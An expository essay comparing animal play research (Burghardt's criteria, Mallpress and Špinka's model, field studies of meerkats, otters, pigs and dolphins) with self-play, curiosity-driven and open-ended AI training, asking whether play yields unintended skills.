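# Does Open-Ended Play in Training Build Skills Its Designers Never Intended?

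## What counts as play in an animal and in a machine

Play is behaviour that resembles hunting, fighting or fleeing but gets the animal no food, mate or safety at the time. Young mammals in particular use a lot of energy on it, and biologists have argued since the nineteenth century over what, if anything, it trains. A similar question has come up in artificial intelligence. Some programs now learn by competing against copies of themselves, some learn in simulated worlds that keep changing, and some run with no assigned task. A few of these programs have developed abilities their designers did not intend.

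A familiar example of animal play is a kitten pouncing on a dead leaf. The leaf is not food, but the kitten crouches and leaps roughly as it will when it hunts mice. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. These agents are programs that observe their surroundings and act on them. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders' score depended only on whether the seekers could see them. The hiders learned to push boxes together into shelters, although the score did not directly reward using boxes. Whether "play" means the same thing in both cases depends on the definition, and the one that much of the animal literature now uses dates only from 2005.

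### Burghardt's five criteria

Before that, observers mostly recognised play by feel, and people more readily say that an animal plays the more it resembles us. Pellis and Pellis (2017), in *Play Behavior*, give the example of young cockroaches, which spar without any of the usual results of a fight. Researchers declined to call this play, though almost anyone would have if the animals had been puppies. Some researchers even classed juvenile rats' wrestling as immature aggression until the neurobiological evidence against that became overwhelming.

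The ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria to get round this. As restated by Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, a behaviour has to meet all five, each in at least one respect:

1. It is not fully functional where it occurs. Some of its elements, or the things it targets, contribute nothing to the animal's current survival.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable, rewarding or done for its own sake.
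3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, clumsy or early, or its steps may come in a different order.
4. The animal repeats it in a similar form, but not a rigidly fixed one.
5. It starts when the animal is fed, healthy and free from serious stress and from strong competing drives such as foraging or mating.

Pleasure is only one of several options in the second criterion, and Burghardt leaves it out of his one-sentence summary because it is hard to show that a turtle or a fish feels pleasure. It is even harder to show this for a machine.

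Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) tested bumblebees against these criteria in *Do bumble bees play?*. They let 45 tagged bees walk from their nest to a feeding area along a clear path, with loose wooden balls on one side and fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days the bees kept leaving the path to climb onto the loose balls and roll them. Food was freely available beyond the balls and rolling one produced none, which counts against a search for food. The movements also differed from those of feeding or mating. The bees rolled balls too often for it to be an accident, and their movements varied too much to be a tic. Their comfortable conditions ruled out the kind of stress that makes caged zoo animals pace. In a separate experiment to test the second criterion, bees learned that one of two coloured chambers held loose balls. They later preferred that colour, so rolling itself had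 worked as a reward.

Pellis and Pellis point out that animals satisfy the criteria by degrees, and that two of the criteria are awkward to apply. They note that adults of some species get immediate benefits from play, which fits poorly with the first criterion, and that mild stress can make animals play more, which fits poorly with the fifth. The fruit flies in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster* are a borderline case. Some of them repeatedly returned to a spinning carousel while others avoided it, and the paper's title calls the behavior "play-like" rather than play.

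Even the kitten with its leaf is a less certain example of play than it seems. In *Are These Cats Playing?*, Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues (2021) note that the five criteria can be difficult to confirm by watching cats. They also discuss an older suggestion that a cat "playing" with live prey is really hunting, but is inhibited by fear of a bite. If so, its exaggerated leaps are functional because they keep it out of reach of the prey's teeth. This objection is weaker for our kitten, since a leaf can't bite. But hunger makes cats go for large toys they otherwise ignore, which we wouldn't expect if they had no competing drives.

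### Exploration, exercise and work

Exploration is the activity most often confused with play. According to Pisula (2008), in *Play and Exploration in Animals*, both are irregular, both borrow movements from other behaviour, and a trivial noise can interrupt either. He separates them by motive, since exploration reduces uncertainty, which the animal finds unpleasant, while play is driven by pleasure. According to *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, an exploring animal finds out what it can do with an object, and a playing animal does something with what it has found. Children given a new toy first examine it with a raised heart rate and a flat expression, then relax and play. Still, the boundary is not sharp. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a paper on the origins of tool use, animals pass easily from one to the other, and neither brings an external reward.

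An animal can get exercise from playing or from fleeing danger, so exercise can't define play. Some biologists think play builds muscle and coordination right away, but that would be a benefit of play rather than part of its definition.

Work is activity done for a payoff outside itself. In an earlier experiment, researchers had trained bumblebees to roll balls to get a reward. An observer might see little difference between those bees and the ones that rolled balls for no outside reward. The difference is where the reward comes from, which is also the main difficulty in deciding what counts as play in a machine.

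### Reward and training in machines

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent acts. It gives the probability of each possible action for each observation. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives during training. In *reinforcement learning*, the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to reward more likely. The procedure aims to maximize the total reward over time, with rewards far in the future usually counting for less, and it does not require the agent to feel anything.

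Rewards come in two kinds. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment when the agent gets something done, such as reaching the exit of a maze. *Intrinsic motivation* means a reward computed from the agent's own learning, for instance from how new a situation is or how badly the agent predicted it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the sum as

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

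where β sets how much curiosity counts. Researchers add the second term because in many tasks the first is nearly always zero, and an agent that moves at random may never reach the exit even once.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* as training in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. It became famous through the board game Go, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). *Open-ended training* is a broader term for training in which the supply of tasks or situations keeps changing and there is no final goal. Self-play can produce such a supply by itself, since each new strategy on one side gives the other side a new problem to solve.

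A *language model* is a network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. One can also treat it as a policy whose observations and actions are text. If its output includes commands to a computer, the model can run programs or steer a simulated body.

### A chess program, a noisy screen and an idle agent

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that began with random play and the rules of chess. It played both sides, searching through possible continuations before each move. The rules gave each finished game a score of −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusted the program's neural network to predict these results better and to favour the moves that the search had favoured. Within four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program.

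The program's training games are repeated without a rigid form, so they easily meet the fourth criterion. They meet the third only weakly, because they differ from ordinary chess only in the random noise that the designers added to the choice of moves so that the program would keep trying alternatives. They fail the second because the program is rewarded only for the result, which is set from outside by the rules. It would be hasty to conclude that they meet the first on the ground that nothing depends on a training game.

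Self-play is closer to work than to play, despite its name. The training run exists to produce these games, and the program picks its moves to win them, as it would in a match. The fifth criterion doesn't apply, since a chess program is never hungry or afraid.

Curiosity is closer to play. The agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) received a reward only for failing to predict what they would see next, and this was enough for them to learn many Atari games. The best-known failure of this approach occurs when the world contains a television that shows random noise. The agent can never learn to predict the picture, so it keeps receiving rewards for watching. Even with a perfect model of the world, its expected reward would equal the entropy of the noise, a measure of how unpredictable the noise is. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty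 Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty reward spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy screen as a goal-directed agent did, and it kept going back after it had found the goal.

An agent watching static looks idle enough to meet the first criterion. It fits the second better than AlphaZero does, because its reward comes from its own prediction errors rather than from success at a task, although engineers chose the formula. The third is hard to apply because watching static has no serious version to compare it with. The agent fits the fourth poorly, since if it holds a remote control it can press the same button forever, which is more like a zoo animal's pacing than play. Its behavior is better described as exploration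 gone wrong, because it seeks out uncertainty that it cannot reduce by looking. Hou and colleagues therefore reward the fall in prediction error from one update of the agent's model to the next. On static the error does not fall, so the reward stays near zero.

The agent with no task is the hardest of these cases. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model coding assistant a body on a simulated island and left it there for thirty hours. They report self-made rules, make-believe, repetition with variation and loosely held goals, but leave open whether the agent enjoyed any of it. One agent laid out a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions and deliberately varied the subject, which meets the fourth criterion. The island reset every hour, so the figures served no lasting purpose, which supports the first. Bowling with cubes for pins plausibly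 meets the third, although the serious form it departs from is a human one. The second is doubtful because a supervising program prompted the assistant to continue whenever it stopped, and in the main runs a text file described it as curious and easily bored, so its behavior can be called spontaneous only with some qualification.

Observing behaviour is enough to judge the first, third and fourth criteria reasonably well, in machines as in bees. The fifth presupposes a body with needs, and a machine with no other task to do is at best analogous to an animal whose needs are met. For the second, engineers can read a machine's reward formula directly, which nobody can do with a bee, but they can learn from it only what training reinforced, not whether the machine finds the activity pleasant or experiences anything at all.

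### Rehearsal and discovery

To *rehearse* is to do something at low stakes that one will later do in earnest. A kitten pouncing on leaves is rehearsing if it later uses the same pounces on mice. Rehearsal requires a movement or routine that already exists in rough form, and makes it faster or more reliable. Discovery adds something new to the repertoire.

AlphaZero's training involved both practice and discovery. Every training game was practice for its later matches, but the program also found the twelve openings that people play most, without having seen a human game. These count as discoveries because they were new to the program, even though chess players had long known them.

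The bees don't fully fit either description. Bumblebees must learn to handle flowers, and Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that rolling balls might help with that. Bees don't roll flowers, so any such benefit would come from *transfer* rather than rehearsal. In transfer, experience with one task improves performance on a different one.

### Three senses of "unintended"

People who call a machine's skill unintended may mean that training gave no reward for the skill itself (*unrewarded*), that the designers did not expect it (*unforeseen*), or that no evaluation measures it (*untested*).

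The hide-and-seek agents show why it is useful to ask separately whether a skill was rewarded, whether it surprised the designers, and whether they later tested it. Seekers eventually learned to ride on top of a box to reach the hiders' shelter. Riding boxes earned no reward, it surprised the designers, and none of the five tests they later gave the agents measures it. Building shelters was also unrewarded, but one of the five tests measures that skill. Surprising skills can be tested too. The island agents found a way of throwing that their designers had not known was possible, and one of the goals in the later evaluation depended on it.

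"Unrewarded" is also ambiguous. The hiders were rewarded for staying hidden, and shelters hid them, so training reinforced pushing boxes as a means to that end. The island agents were unrewarded in a stronger sense, because they received no reward of any kind. Readers can check which sense applies from the reward formula, and what the tests leave out from the list of tests. It is harder to verify that a skill was unforeseen, because the claim usually rests on what the designers say afterwards, unless they wrote down their expectations before training began.

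## Play as practice for particular adult skills

The oldest scientific explanation of play is that it is practice. Karl Groos, a German philosopher and psychologist, proposed it in *The Play of Animals*, published in English in 1898, where he called play "instinctive activity exerted for purposes of practice or exercise, and without serious intent". On this view, pouncing on leaves makes a kitten better at catching mice when it grows up. Biologists now call this the *practice hypothesis*, the idea that play improves particular skills an animal will need later, such as hunting, fighting or mating.

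Young animals seem to play at what matters to adults of their species. Lion cubs stalk and pounce, while antelope fawns gallop and leap, as the zoologist Lynda Sharpe points out in Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007). This suggests that play is practice for adult skills, but a lion cub has a lion's body and reflexes, so its play would look like hunting even if it trained nothing.

Groos's claim also doesn't explain why a kitten that needs to get better at hunting would play instead of hunt. Hunting ought to be the best practice, because a real mouse dodges and hides in ways that a leaf doesn't. A kitten that catches a mouse gets a meal, whereas playing uses up energy and provides no food.

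### A model of when play pays

Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, suggest that the real activity may be too dangerous for a beginner. They tested the idea in a mathematical model in which play uses more energy than foraging, brings in no food and teaches less per session. Its only advantage is safety, since a young animal can play close to its mother at a quiet moment but has to cross open ground to forage.

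The model follows a young mammal over 200 time steps, from when it can first move about freely until it is old enough to breed. At each step, it can use the time left over after basic feeding and sleep to look for extra food, play or rest. Three numbers describe its situation: its energy reserves (up to 300 units), its ability (0 to 100 points) and the time. It starves if its energy runs out. At each of the first 50 steps, its mother gives it milk worth 3 units with probability 0.7. The animal scores 1 if it is alive at the end with at least 150 units, which is enough energy to breed, and 0 otherwise.

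Mallpress and Špinka made several versions, which differ in what ability does. In the version that best fits a grazing animal such as a gazelle, ability makes foraging safer by helping the animal to escape from predators. These are the standard values for one step:

| Choice | Energy used | Food gained | Risk of death from predators | Chance of gaining a point of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 2 | 5 units, with probability 0.7 | 0.005 for a novice, falling steadily to 0.0002 at full ability | 0.8 |
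| Play | 3 | none | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Rest | 1 | none | 0.0001 | none |

From these rules one can reconstruct the value of playing. For an animal that no longer gets milk, it is

U_play(x, a, t) = (1 − m) × [s × U\*(x − c, a + 1, t + 1) + (1 − s) × U\*(x − c, a, t + 1)]

Here x is energy, a is ability and t is time. U\* is the chance of finishing with a score of 1 if the animal makes the best choice at every later step. An animal that plays survives the step with probability 1 − m, where m is 0.0002, and uses c = 3 units of energy. It gains a point of ability with probability s = 0.5, and otherwise its ability stays the same. Before weaning, the equation also averages over whether the milk arrives. The equation for foraging has the same form, with extra terms for whether the animal finds food and a risk that depends on ability.

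Each value depends on values one step later, so a computer calculates them backwards, using a technique called stochastic dynamic programming. It starts with the known scores at the last step and works out the values of foraging, playing and resting one step earlier. It keeps the highest value for each combination of energy and ability, then repeats the process until it reaches the first step.

In the equation, playing adds nothing to the score directly. It raises the score only if the extra ability improves the animal's later prospects by more than the lost energy reduces them.

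A novice that spends 40 steps foraging gains about 40 × 0.8 = 32 points of ability. If its risk of death stays at the novice level throughout, its chance of surviving is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. If it plays instead, it gains only 20 points, but its chance of surviving is 0.9998⁴⁰, or about 99%. In the full model, a forager's risk falls as it learns, which raises its chance of surviving only to about 84%.

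An animal that plays until weaning has a slightly better chance of survival, even though it must later make up the energy it spent. Suppose an animal starts with 100 units of energy and always finds the average amount of food and milk. If it plays until weaning, it will have about 55 units left. It must then forage 98 times to reach 150 by the end, and can rest for the remaining steps. Its overall chance of survival is about 81%. If it rests until weaning, it needs to forage only 58 times, but it makes its first trips with no skill, and its chance of survival is about 79%. An animal that forages from the first step also needs 58 trips, starts with no skill, and has about a 79% chance of survival.

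Mallpress and Špinka's full calculation, which includes bad luck in finding food, gives a similar result. Animals that start with 100 units and always make the best choice spend all their spare time playing until weaning. After that, most of them switch to foraging, and some play continues until about step 150.

### Where the model is fragile

Mallpress and Špinka tested how much the result depended on the numbers by changing one value at a time and checking whether play still made up at least 5% of the animal's choices over the whole period. The gazelle version was fairly robust. Play stayed above that threshold when it used up to 5 units of energy, or when its chance of improving ability fell as low as 0.3. The result depended more on the difference in danger between foraging and playing. A novice forager had to face a risk of at least 0.0012 per step, six times the risk of playing. The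 explanation therefore doesn't work where young animals are about as safe foraging as playing.

The version that best fits a cat is much more fragile. In it, ability raises the chance of catching prey, from 0.1 for a novice to 0.9 for an expert, but doesn't affect safety. Play falls below the 5% mark if a novice succeeds more than one time in ten, or if the chance of improving through play is below 0.5. Play also depends on the mother providing enough food for long enough, and is almost never worthwhile after weaning. The version is fragile partly because of the 5% mark itself. Even with the standard values, only about 40% of the animals are playing at any time during the first 30 steps, and play stops by step 50. Play therefore makes up only 6% to 10% of all choices, so a small change in any value can push it below the mark. Still, the kitten example made the practice hypothesis attractive,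 and the model supports it only if kittens are very bad hunters with very reliable mothers.

In the remaining versions, ability raises the chance of breeding at the end. An animal like the rat, which lives in groups but looks for food alone, learns nothing about courtship or fighting rivals from foraging. Play is then worthwhile under almost any conditions, even if a session has only a 1% chance of teaching anything. Mallpress and Špinka admit that this is not very surprising, because they made play the only way to learn. For wolves and dolphins, which hunt together, they assume that hunting teaches social skills better than play does. Play is still worthwhile, because the animal can gain its last points of ability safely. But play becomes very rare if energy above the minimum also improves breeding, as they think it would in many species.

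The versions also differ in when the animal should play. Play that makes foraging safer or more productive should come early, since learning to escape doesn't help once the dangerous trips are over, while play that only helps with breeding can come later. In several mammals, play increases, peaks around weaning and then declines. Only the wolf and dolphin version produces this pattern, but the comparison is a little unfair because the model starts when the young can already forage, so it may miss very early play.

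A deeper problem is that the model doesn't distinguish play from drills. The equation would be the same for an animal that repeated a single movement, as an athlete does in training, and such drills are often a faster way to learn a fixed skill. Mallpress and Špinka can only speculate about why animals don't drill. Varied practice may suit animals better because real prey and real ground are never quite the same twice. Play may also train several abilities at once, or lead to new ways of doing things. These suggestions all depart from Groos, because they make play useful for general abilities or for situations that the animal can't rehearse.

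The model therefore shows that play could be worthwhile as practice, but not that it is, since the model assumes the benefit. In the gazelle version, most survivors have reached full ability by step 150, and they learned most of it by foraging. Animals that played and animals that didn't could then be equally skilled as adults. Play would still have helped by preventing deaths while the animals were growing up, but a researcher who measured only adult skill would miss that benefit.

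### Cats, meerkats and otters

*Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation* (Caro, 1980) is the most direct test on kittens, and its result was negative. Kittens raised with toys and kittens raised without them hunted equally well as adults, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The design has an advantage over most of those below because the amount of object play depended partly on whether toys were available, not only on how lively each kitten was.

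In his doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, Caro reports that meeting real prey as kittens did make cats better at catching it as adults. But the cats specialised in the kind of prey they had met and showed little improvement with other kinds. If experience with one kind of live animal does little to help a cat catch another, pouncing on a ball of wool is unlikely to help it much in catching mice.

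Mother cats also encouraged their kittens to interact with prey, and kittens that met prey with their mother present became more competent. Kittens can therefore practise on real prey under supervision, an option missing from Mallpress and Špinka's model. In that model, animals play because real practice is dangerous or unproductive for beginners. A mother that brings prey to her kittens removes much of that difficulty, so they have less need to practise through play.

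The experiment isn't conclusive, for two reasons. Kittens without toys could still pounce on their littermates, so Caro was comparing kittens with more and less object play and had no group that didn't play at all. He also found that experience of prey in adulthood improved hunting, and that some kittens that hunted poorly became competent adults. Toys could therefore have given kittens a head start that had disappeared by the time of the test, and a few weeks' head start might matter a good deal to a newly weaned cat.

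Meerkats are a good species for testing whether play fighting makes better fighters. These small mongooses live in groups where a dominant pair does most of the breeding. Animals win dominance in serious fights, so fighting skill strongly affects their chances of breeding. Sharpe spent years in the Kalahari desert studying wild groups that were used to people. To find out whether play strengthens social bonds, she followed 45 pups from eight litters throughout their lives. She drew coloured rings on their tails with marker pens each morning, because only the tails reliably stuck out of a pile of wrestling pups.

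Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, found large differences in how much individual pups played. In one litter of nine, one pup played twice as often as two of the others. But she reports that play fighting did not improve a meerkat's later fighting. The animals that won the dominant position had played no more often as pups than the littermates they defeated, and had been no more successful in play.

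Comparing littermates makes this result stronger, because they share a mother, a group and a season. The most obvious bias would also have favoured the practice hypothesis. Meerkat pups play more when they have eaten more, and pups bigger than their siblings are more likely to become dominant. Future winners should therefore have played more even if play taught them nothing, but Sharpe found no such difference. The best remaining defence of the hypothesis is that play did teach the pups something, but used energy they would otherwise have put into growth, and the lost growth offset the gain in skill.

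Sharpe goes further and concludes that play is unlikely to serve these purposes in any mammal. She reasons that if play could improve fighting, meerkats would surely use it that way, because fighting matters so much to them. But meerkats may have less to learn about fighting than other mammals do. If size and age decide most meerkat fights, skill would add little, however an animal acquired it.

Otters in zoos often lie on their backs and pass a stone quickly between their paws. The movements look like those they use to get meat out of crabs and mussels, so Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, tested whether frequent jugglers are better at extracting food. They studied 44 Asian small-clawed otters, which eat mostly crabs and shellfish, and six smooth-coated otters, which eat mostly fish, at three sites in Britain. They recorded each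 otter's behaviour every three minutes, for about twelve hours per otter. Then they hid minced meat in screw-top medicine bottles, in tennis balls with a hole cut in them and between pairs of toy bricks, and gave each group up to twenty minutes with each puzzle.

Otters that juggled more were no more likely to solve a puzzle, and they were no faster when they did solve one. The small-clawed otters did not juggle significantly more than the fish-eating otters, but there were only six fish-eaters, too few to conclude much about the species.

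The otter study is weaker evidence than the meerkat study. Allison and colleagues list several reasons why a real benefit might not have shown up. Many of the older otters had arthritis, some animals may have been wary of the strange objects, and an otter can have skilful paws without understanding how a bottle opens. Frequent jugglers also spent more time handling the puzzles, and some smooth-coated otters kept playing with a puzzle after it had broken open, without eating the meat. How fast an animal gets the food is a poor measure of dexterity if the animal would rather play. The timing is also a problem, because the practice hypothesis is about juvenile play and adult skill, while this study measured juggling and performance over the same period in otters of all ages.

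The otters also juggled more when they were hungry, at least outdoors. Animals usually start playing when they have had enough to eat, so some of the juggling may have been foraging movements made when there was no food to find. If so, the study is weaker evidence about play than it seems.

### When healthier animals play more

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from observing how much young animals choose to play and how well they do later. But play depends on health. A cub that is well fed and free of parasites has energy to spare for play and is also more likely to grow up strong, so play and adult strength would go together even if play contributed nothing. Allison and colleagues cite experimental support for the link between food and play from a feeding study in which meerkat pups played more once they had eaten enough and no longer needed to beg.

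The possibility that good health explains both play and its apparent benefits is hardest to rule out in bears. *Juvenile survival and benefits of play behaviour in brown bears* (Robert and Johanna Fagen, 2004) linked play in brown bear cubs to survival, but healthy cubs would be expected to survive more often anyway. Even if the link holds among cubs in equally good condition, it does not identify a skill. Mallpress and Špinka cite the bears as a case where the long-term benefit seems real but nobody knows how play would produce it. A cub might survive because it ran faster, because it coped better with stress, or because a mother who was able to let her cubs play was also good at protecting them.

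Studies of Belding's ground squirrels, burrowing rodents of the western United States, come closer to identifying a particular skill. Scott Nunes and colleagues found that young squirrels that play-fought more had better motor skills. Allison and colleagues attribute this to the constant need to react to a partner's moves. Nunes later studied females when they were a year old, and *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats* (2024) cites his work as linking play to reproductive success. A squirrel in good condition might well be both more playful and better coordinated, so the motor result has the same weakness as the bear findings. The link to breeding is even harder to interpret, because coordination is only one of many things that could help a female raise young.

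*Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth* (Andreas Berghänel, Oliver Schülke and Julia Ostner, 2015), a study of wild Assamese macaques, deals with this objection best. According to the summary in *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes* (2026), young monkeys that played more were earlier to acquire skills such as leaping. But they also grew more slowly. If the playful monkeys had simply been the well-fed ones, they should have grown faster. Pod Academy's *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys* adds that young males played more than young females and grew more slowly, and that play continued in seasons when there was less food. The usual explanation, that healthy animals have energy to spare, therefore fits these monkeys poorly.

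The influence could still have run the other way, since a monkey that can already leap has more ways to play. Or a monkey whose nervous system matures early might both leap and play sooner. Observation alone therefore cannot justify the word "drives" in the title. The skills also appeared during infancy, so the macaques are good evidence that play speeds up basic motor development but weaker evidence for Groos's view that it prepares animals for adult life. The idea that the males' play will help them defeat rivals years later is a guess.

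According to the review of great apes, young wild chimpanzees' social play is associated with when they first travel independently, first groom animals outside their family and first try to mate, among other milestones. These have little in common as skills, so general maturity may again explain the link. A chimpanzee that develops quickly would reach all of them early, and would probably play a lot too.

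Blumstein, Chung and Smith (2013) studied yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels from the mountains of western North America. The Scientist reports that researchers recorded more than 27,000 social interactions in Colorado, including both play and real fights. They ranked the young animals by who won in play, and this rank correlated with dominance later in life. The study is often cited as evidence that play is practice for adult skills, but it didn't measure whether play improves those skills.

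This shows that winning at play predicts winning later, but not that playing more makes a marmot more dominant. A marmot that is heavier or bolder than its neighbours would win more often at both ages without any benefit from practice. Strength could produce the whole correlation, so good health isn't needed as a separate explanation. The result still contrasts with the meerkats, where success in play did not predict later dominance.

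### What play fighting did for pigs

Pigs allow a more controlled test because researchers can stage the later fights. In *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020) counted how often each of 263 piglets from 24 litters play-fought before weaning. When the pigs were eight weeks old, the researchers put pairs that had never met in an arena until one pig retreated. They compared 19 pairs in which both pigs had play-fought more than the median with 19 pairs in which both had play-fought less. The more playful pigs had averaged about 41 recorded play fights and the others about 13.

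Weller and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how long fights lasted, how many scratches the pigs got, or how far their blood sugar and lactate rose. But the effect of weight differed. Among the playful pairs, the winners were heavier than the losers, and fights became more taxing mainly as the loser's weight increased. This would be expected if each pig fights until it reaches its own limit, because a heavier loser can hold out longer. Among the less playful pairs, weight did not predict the winner, and fights with a light loser tended to be more taxing.

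Weller and colleagues suggest that play fighting taught the playful pigs how strong they were. A light pig gives up before it gets badly hurt if it knows it is light, but may otherwise fight for too long. If this is right, play trains judgement rather than technique, and studies that only count victories would miss this effect.

There are reasons to be cautious. The researchers worked out their explanation only after the results contradicted their prediction that playful pigs would assess their opponents as well as themselves, and would give up sooner against a heavier one. If the playful pigs did have better judgement, we might also expect their fights to have been less taxing overall, and they weren't. Each pair contained two pigs with similar experience, so the study didn't test whether a playful pig would beat an unplayful one. In the team's other work, more play fighting was associated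 with more contest wins in females but fewer in males. It is hard to see why practice would make males worse. Perhaps play fighting means something different for each sex, or perhaps one of the two effects is due to chance.

The health problem applies to the pigs too. Piglets compete for the best teats soon after birth, before they start to play, and the winners may get more milk. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that well-fed, dominant piglets may have ended up in the playful group and their lower-ranking siblings in the other. The playful pigs were not significantly heavier, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Half of the litters could mix with a neighbouring litter, to give them a wider range of experience. But earlier work had found that mixing doesn't change how often piglets play, so the pigs themselves still largely determined how much they played.

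### Dolphins and orangutans

The strongest recent support for the idea that play is practice comes from wild dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Adult males there form alliances of two or three that keep a single female with them for hours or weeks, synchronising their movements and calls as they do so. In *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins*, Holmes, Krützen and colleagues (2024) studied how young males imitate this behaviour in play years before they can breed. The juveniles play in small groups, taking turns in the "male" and "female" roles. The researchers compared observations of play from 1998 to 2003 with up to 22 years of genetic paternity tests for each male. Males that spent more time playing the male role later fathered more offspring.

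The details of the play also fit the idea that it is practice. In *Playful Young Male Dolphins in Western Australia*, an account for the Sarasota Dolphin Research Program, Kathryn Holmes explains that juvenile males spent more time in the male role than females did. Pairs with strong bonds, which are likely to become allies, were more likely to synchronise their play. The juveniles also made "pops", a call that adult males use to tell a female to stay close. Juvenile pops are erratic, while adult pops have a regular rhythm, so young males have something to improve through practice, though the rhythm might also become regular with age alone.

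This is better evidence than a link between play in general and survival, because the researchers compared time spent in a particular role with success in the activity that the role imitates. But the males chose how much to play, and a healthy or sociable juvenile might have played more and also fathered more young for reasons unrelated to play. Playing together may also strengthen the friendships that later become alliances, and a male with good allies has better access to females. In that case, play would have caused the extra offspring without improving anyone's skills. Holmes leaves open whether play helps males choose their friends.

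If play is practice, animals should also play most at the skills their surroundings demand. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (2024) compares young wild orangutans at two sites in Indonesia, Suaq and Tuanan. Adults at Suaq regularly use sticks as tools to get food, and the young there kept playing alone with objects to a later age than the young at Tuanan. This fits the idea that playing with sticks is practice for using them. A difference in health would not easily explain why only one kind of play lasted longer. But young orangutans at Suaq also see their mothers handle sticks far more often, and they could be copying their mothers without learning anything useful.

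A second difference between the sites is harder to use as evidence. Solitary climbing and swinging peaked more sharply at Tuanan, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that this has to do with the trees, which are small and flexible at Tuanan and large and uneven at Suaq. But the trees could have explained a sharper peak at Suaq just as well, since an uneven canopy might take more practice to move through. To test whether play is practice, researchers would have to predict beforehand which forest is harder to learn.

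Researchers in the field studies could not control which animals played. Sharpe notes that she could not stop wild meerkats from playing, and she doubts that anyone can do so in captivity without disrupting much else in a young animal's life. Experimenters have nevertheless tried it with laboratory rats. Extra food makes some animals play more, but it also makes them healthier, so researchers cannot tell whether play or better health explains any later advantage. Caro's method of changing what the animals have to play with avoids both problems. It would be even more informative if researchers tested the animals soon after weaning, when Mallpress and Špinka's model implies that a small lead in skill should matter most.

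## Play as training for unexpected events

Mallpress and Špinka could only guess why young animals play so loosely when a drill would teach a fixed movement faster. Two decades earlier, Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) had proposed in *Mammalian Play* that play prepares an animal for suddenly losing control, such as when it slips and falls. They called this idea *training for the unexpected*. If they are right, researchers who looked for better fighting in meerkats or quicker paws in otters were looking for the wrong benefit.

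An animal has to fall to learn how to recover from a fall. A fall during a real chase could kill it, so a young animal is better off losing control at a quiet moment, with a partner that won't hurt it. It does this by *self-handicapping*, or deliberately giving up control or advantage. A lamb running downhill might add a twisting leap that makes it land badly, and a large puppy might flop onto its back under a small one. The animal then regains control with the kind of movement it would use outside play, and soon gives it up again.

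Špinka and colleagues think this rapid switching gives the animal a wider range of movements for getting out of trouble and teaches it to cope emotionally with a sudden shock. They suggest that the hormonal and brain responses behind the switching produce the state people call "having fun". They also think the switching is mentally demanding, which would limit which species play and at what ages. In *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, a 2025 review of play in captive animals, St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues add that animals that play may come to expect that they can handle difficulty.

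### Why the training looks clumsy

If play is practice for catching mice, a kitten should repeat the pounce that works, and its pounces should become more alike as it improves. If play is training for the unexpected, the failed pounces are the useful ones, because the kitten can't learn about missing from pounces that land. It should leap too high, come in from odd angles and keep varying its pounces, even after it has mastered the ordinary one.

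Young animals are clumsy anyway, so clumsiness alone is poor evidence of self-handicapping. A kitten that tumbles because it can't yet jump properly isn't handicapping itself. The theory gains support only when an animal moves awkwardly even though it could have moved well.

An animal that deliberately loses control in play can still fall in unexpected ways, because it doesn't choose how it lands. Speed, uneven ground and a partner's reactions all add something it can't foresee. There is a stronger case for calling the fall expected when the animal plays alone on a flat floor.

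### Four predictions

Špinka and colleagues drew 24 predictions from their theory and compared them with those of four rival explanations. Four of these predictions distinguish the theory especially well from the view that play is practice: players handicap themselves, new or unpredictable things set off play, animals that have played recover better from physical mishaps, and they cope better with emotional shocks.

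Self-handicapping is easy to find in rats. A young rat plays by trying to touch the back of its partner's neck with its snout. The partner may respond by rolling onto its back, so that the attacker stands on top of it. This looks like giving up an advantage, although the rat underneath can still reach for the attacker's neck. The behavior fits the prediction that animals handicap themselves in play, but it is weak evidence that play trains them for unexpected events, because a rat might also roll over simply to keep the game going.

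The evidence on novelty supports the theory only weakly. St John Wallis and colleagues report that farmed peccaries, which are pig-like animals, played more after their keepers gave them a ball, a hose and a see-saw. Elephants played more when they could go into an outdoor yard overnight. But extra objects and room make play easier as well as less predictable, so novelty may not explain these increases. The bumblebees also kept rolling balls long after the balls had stopped being new, though the theory concerns mammals.

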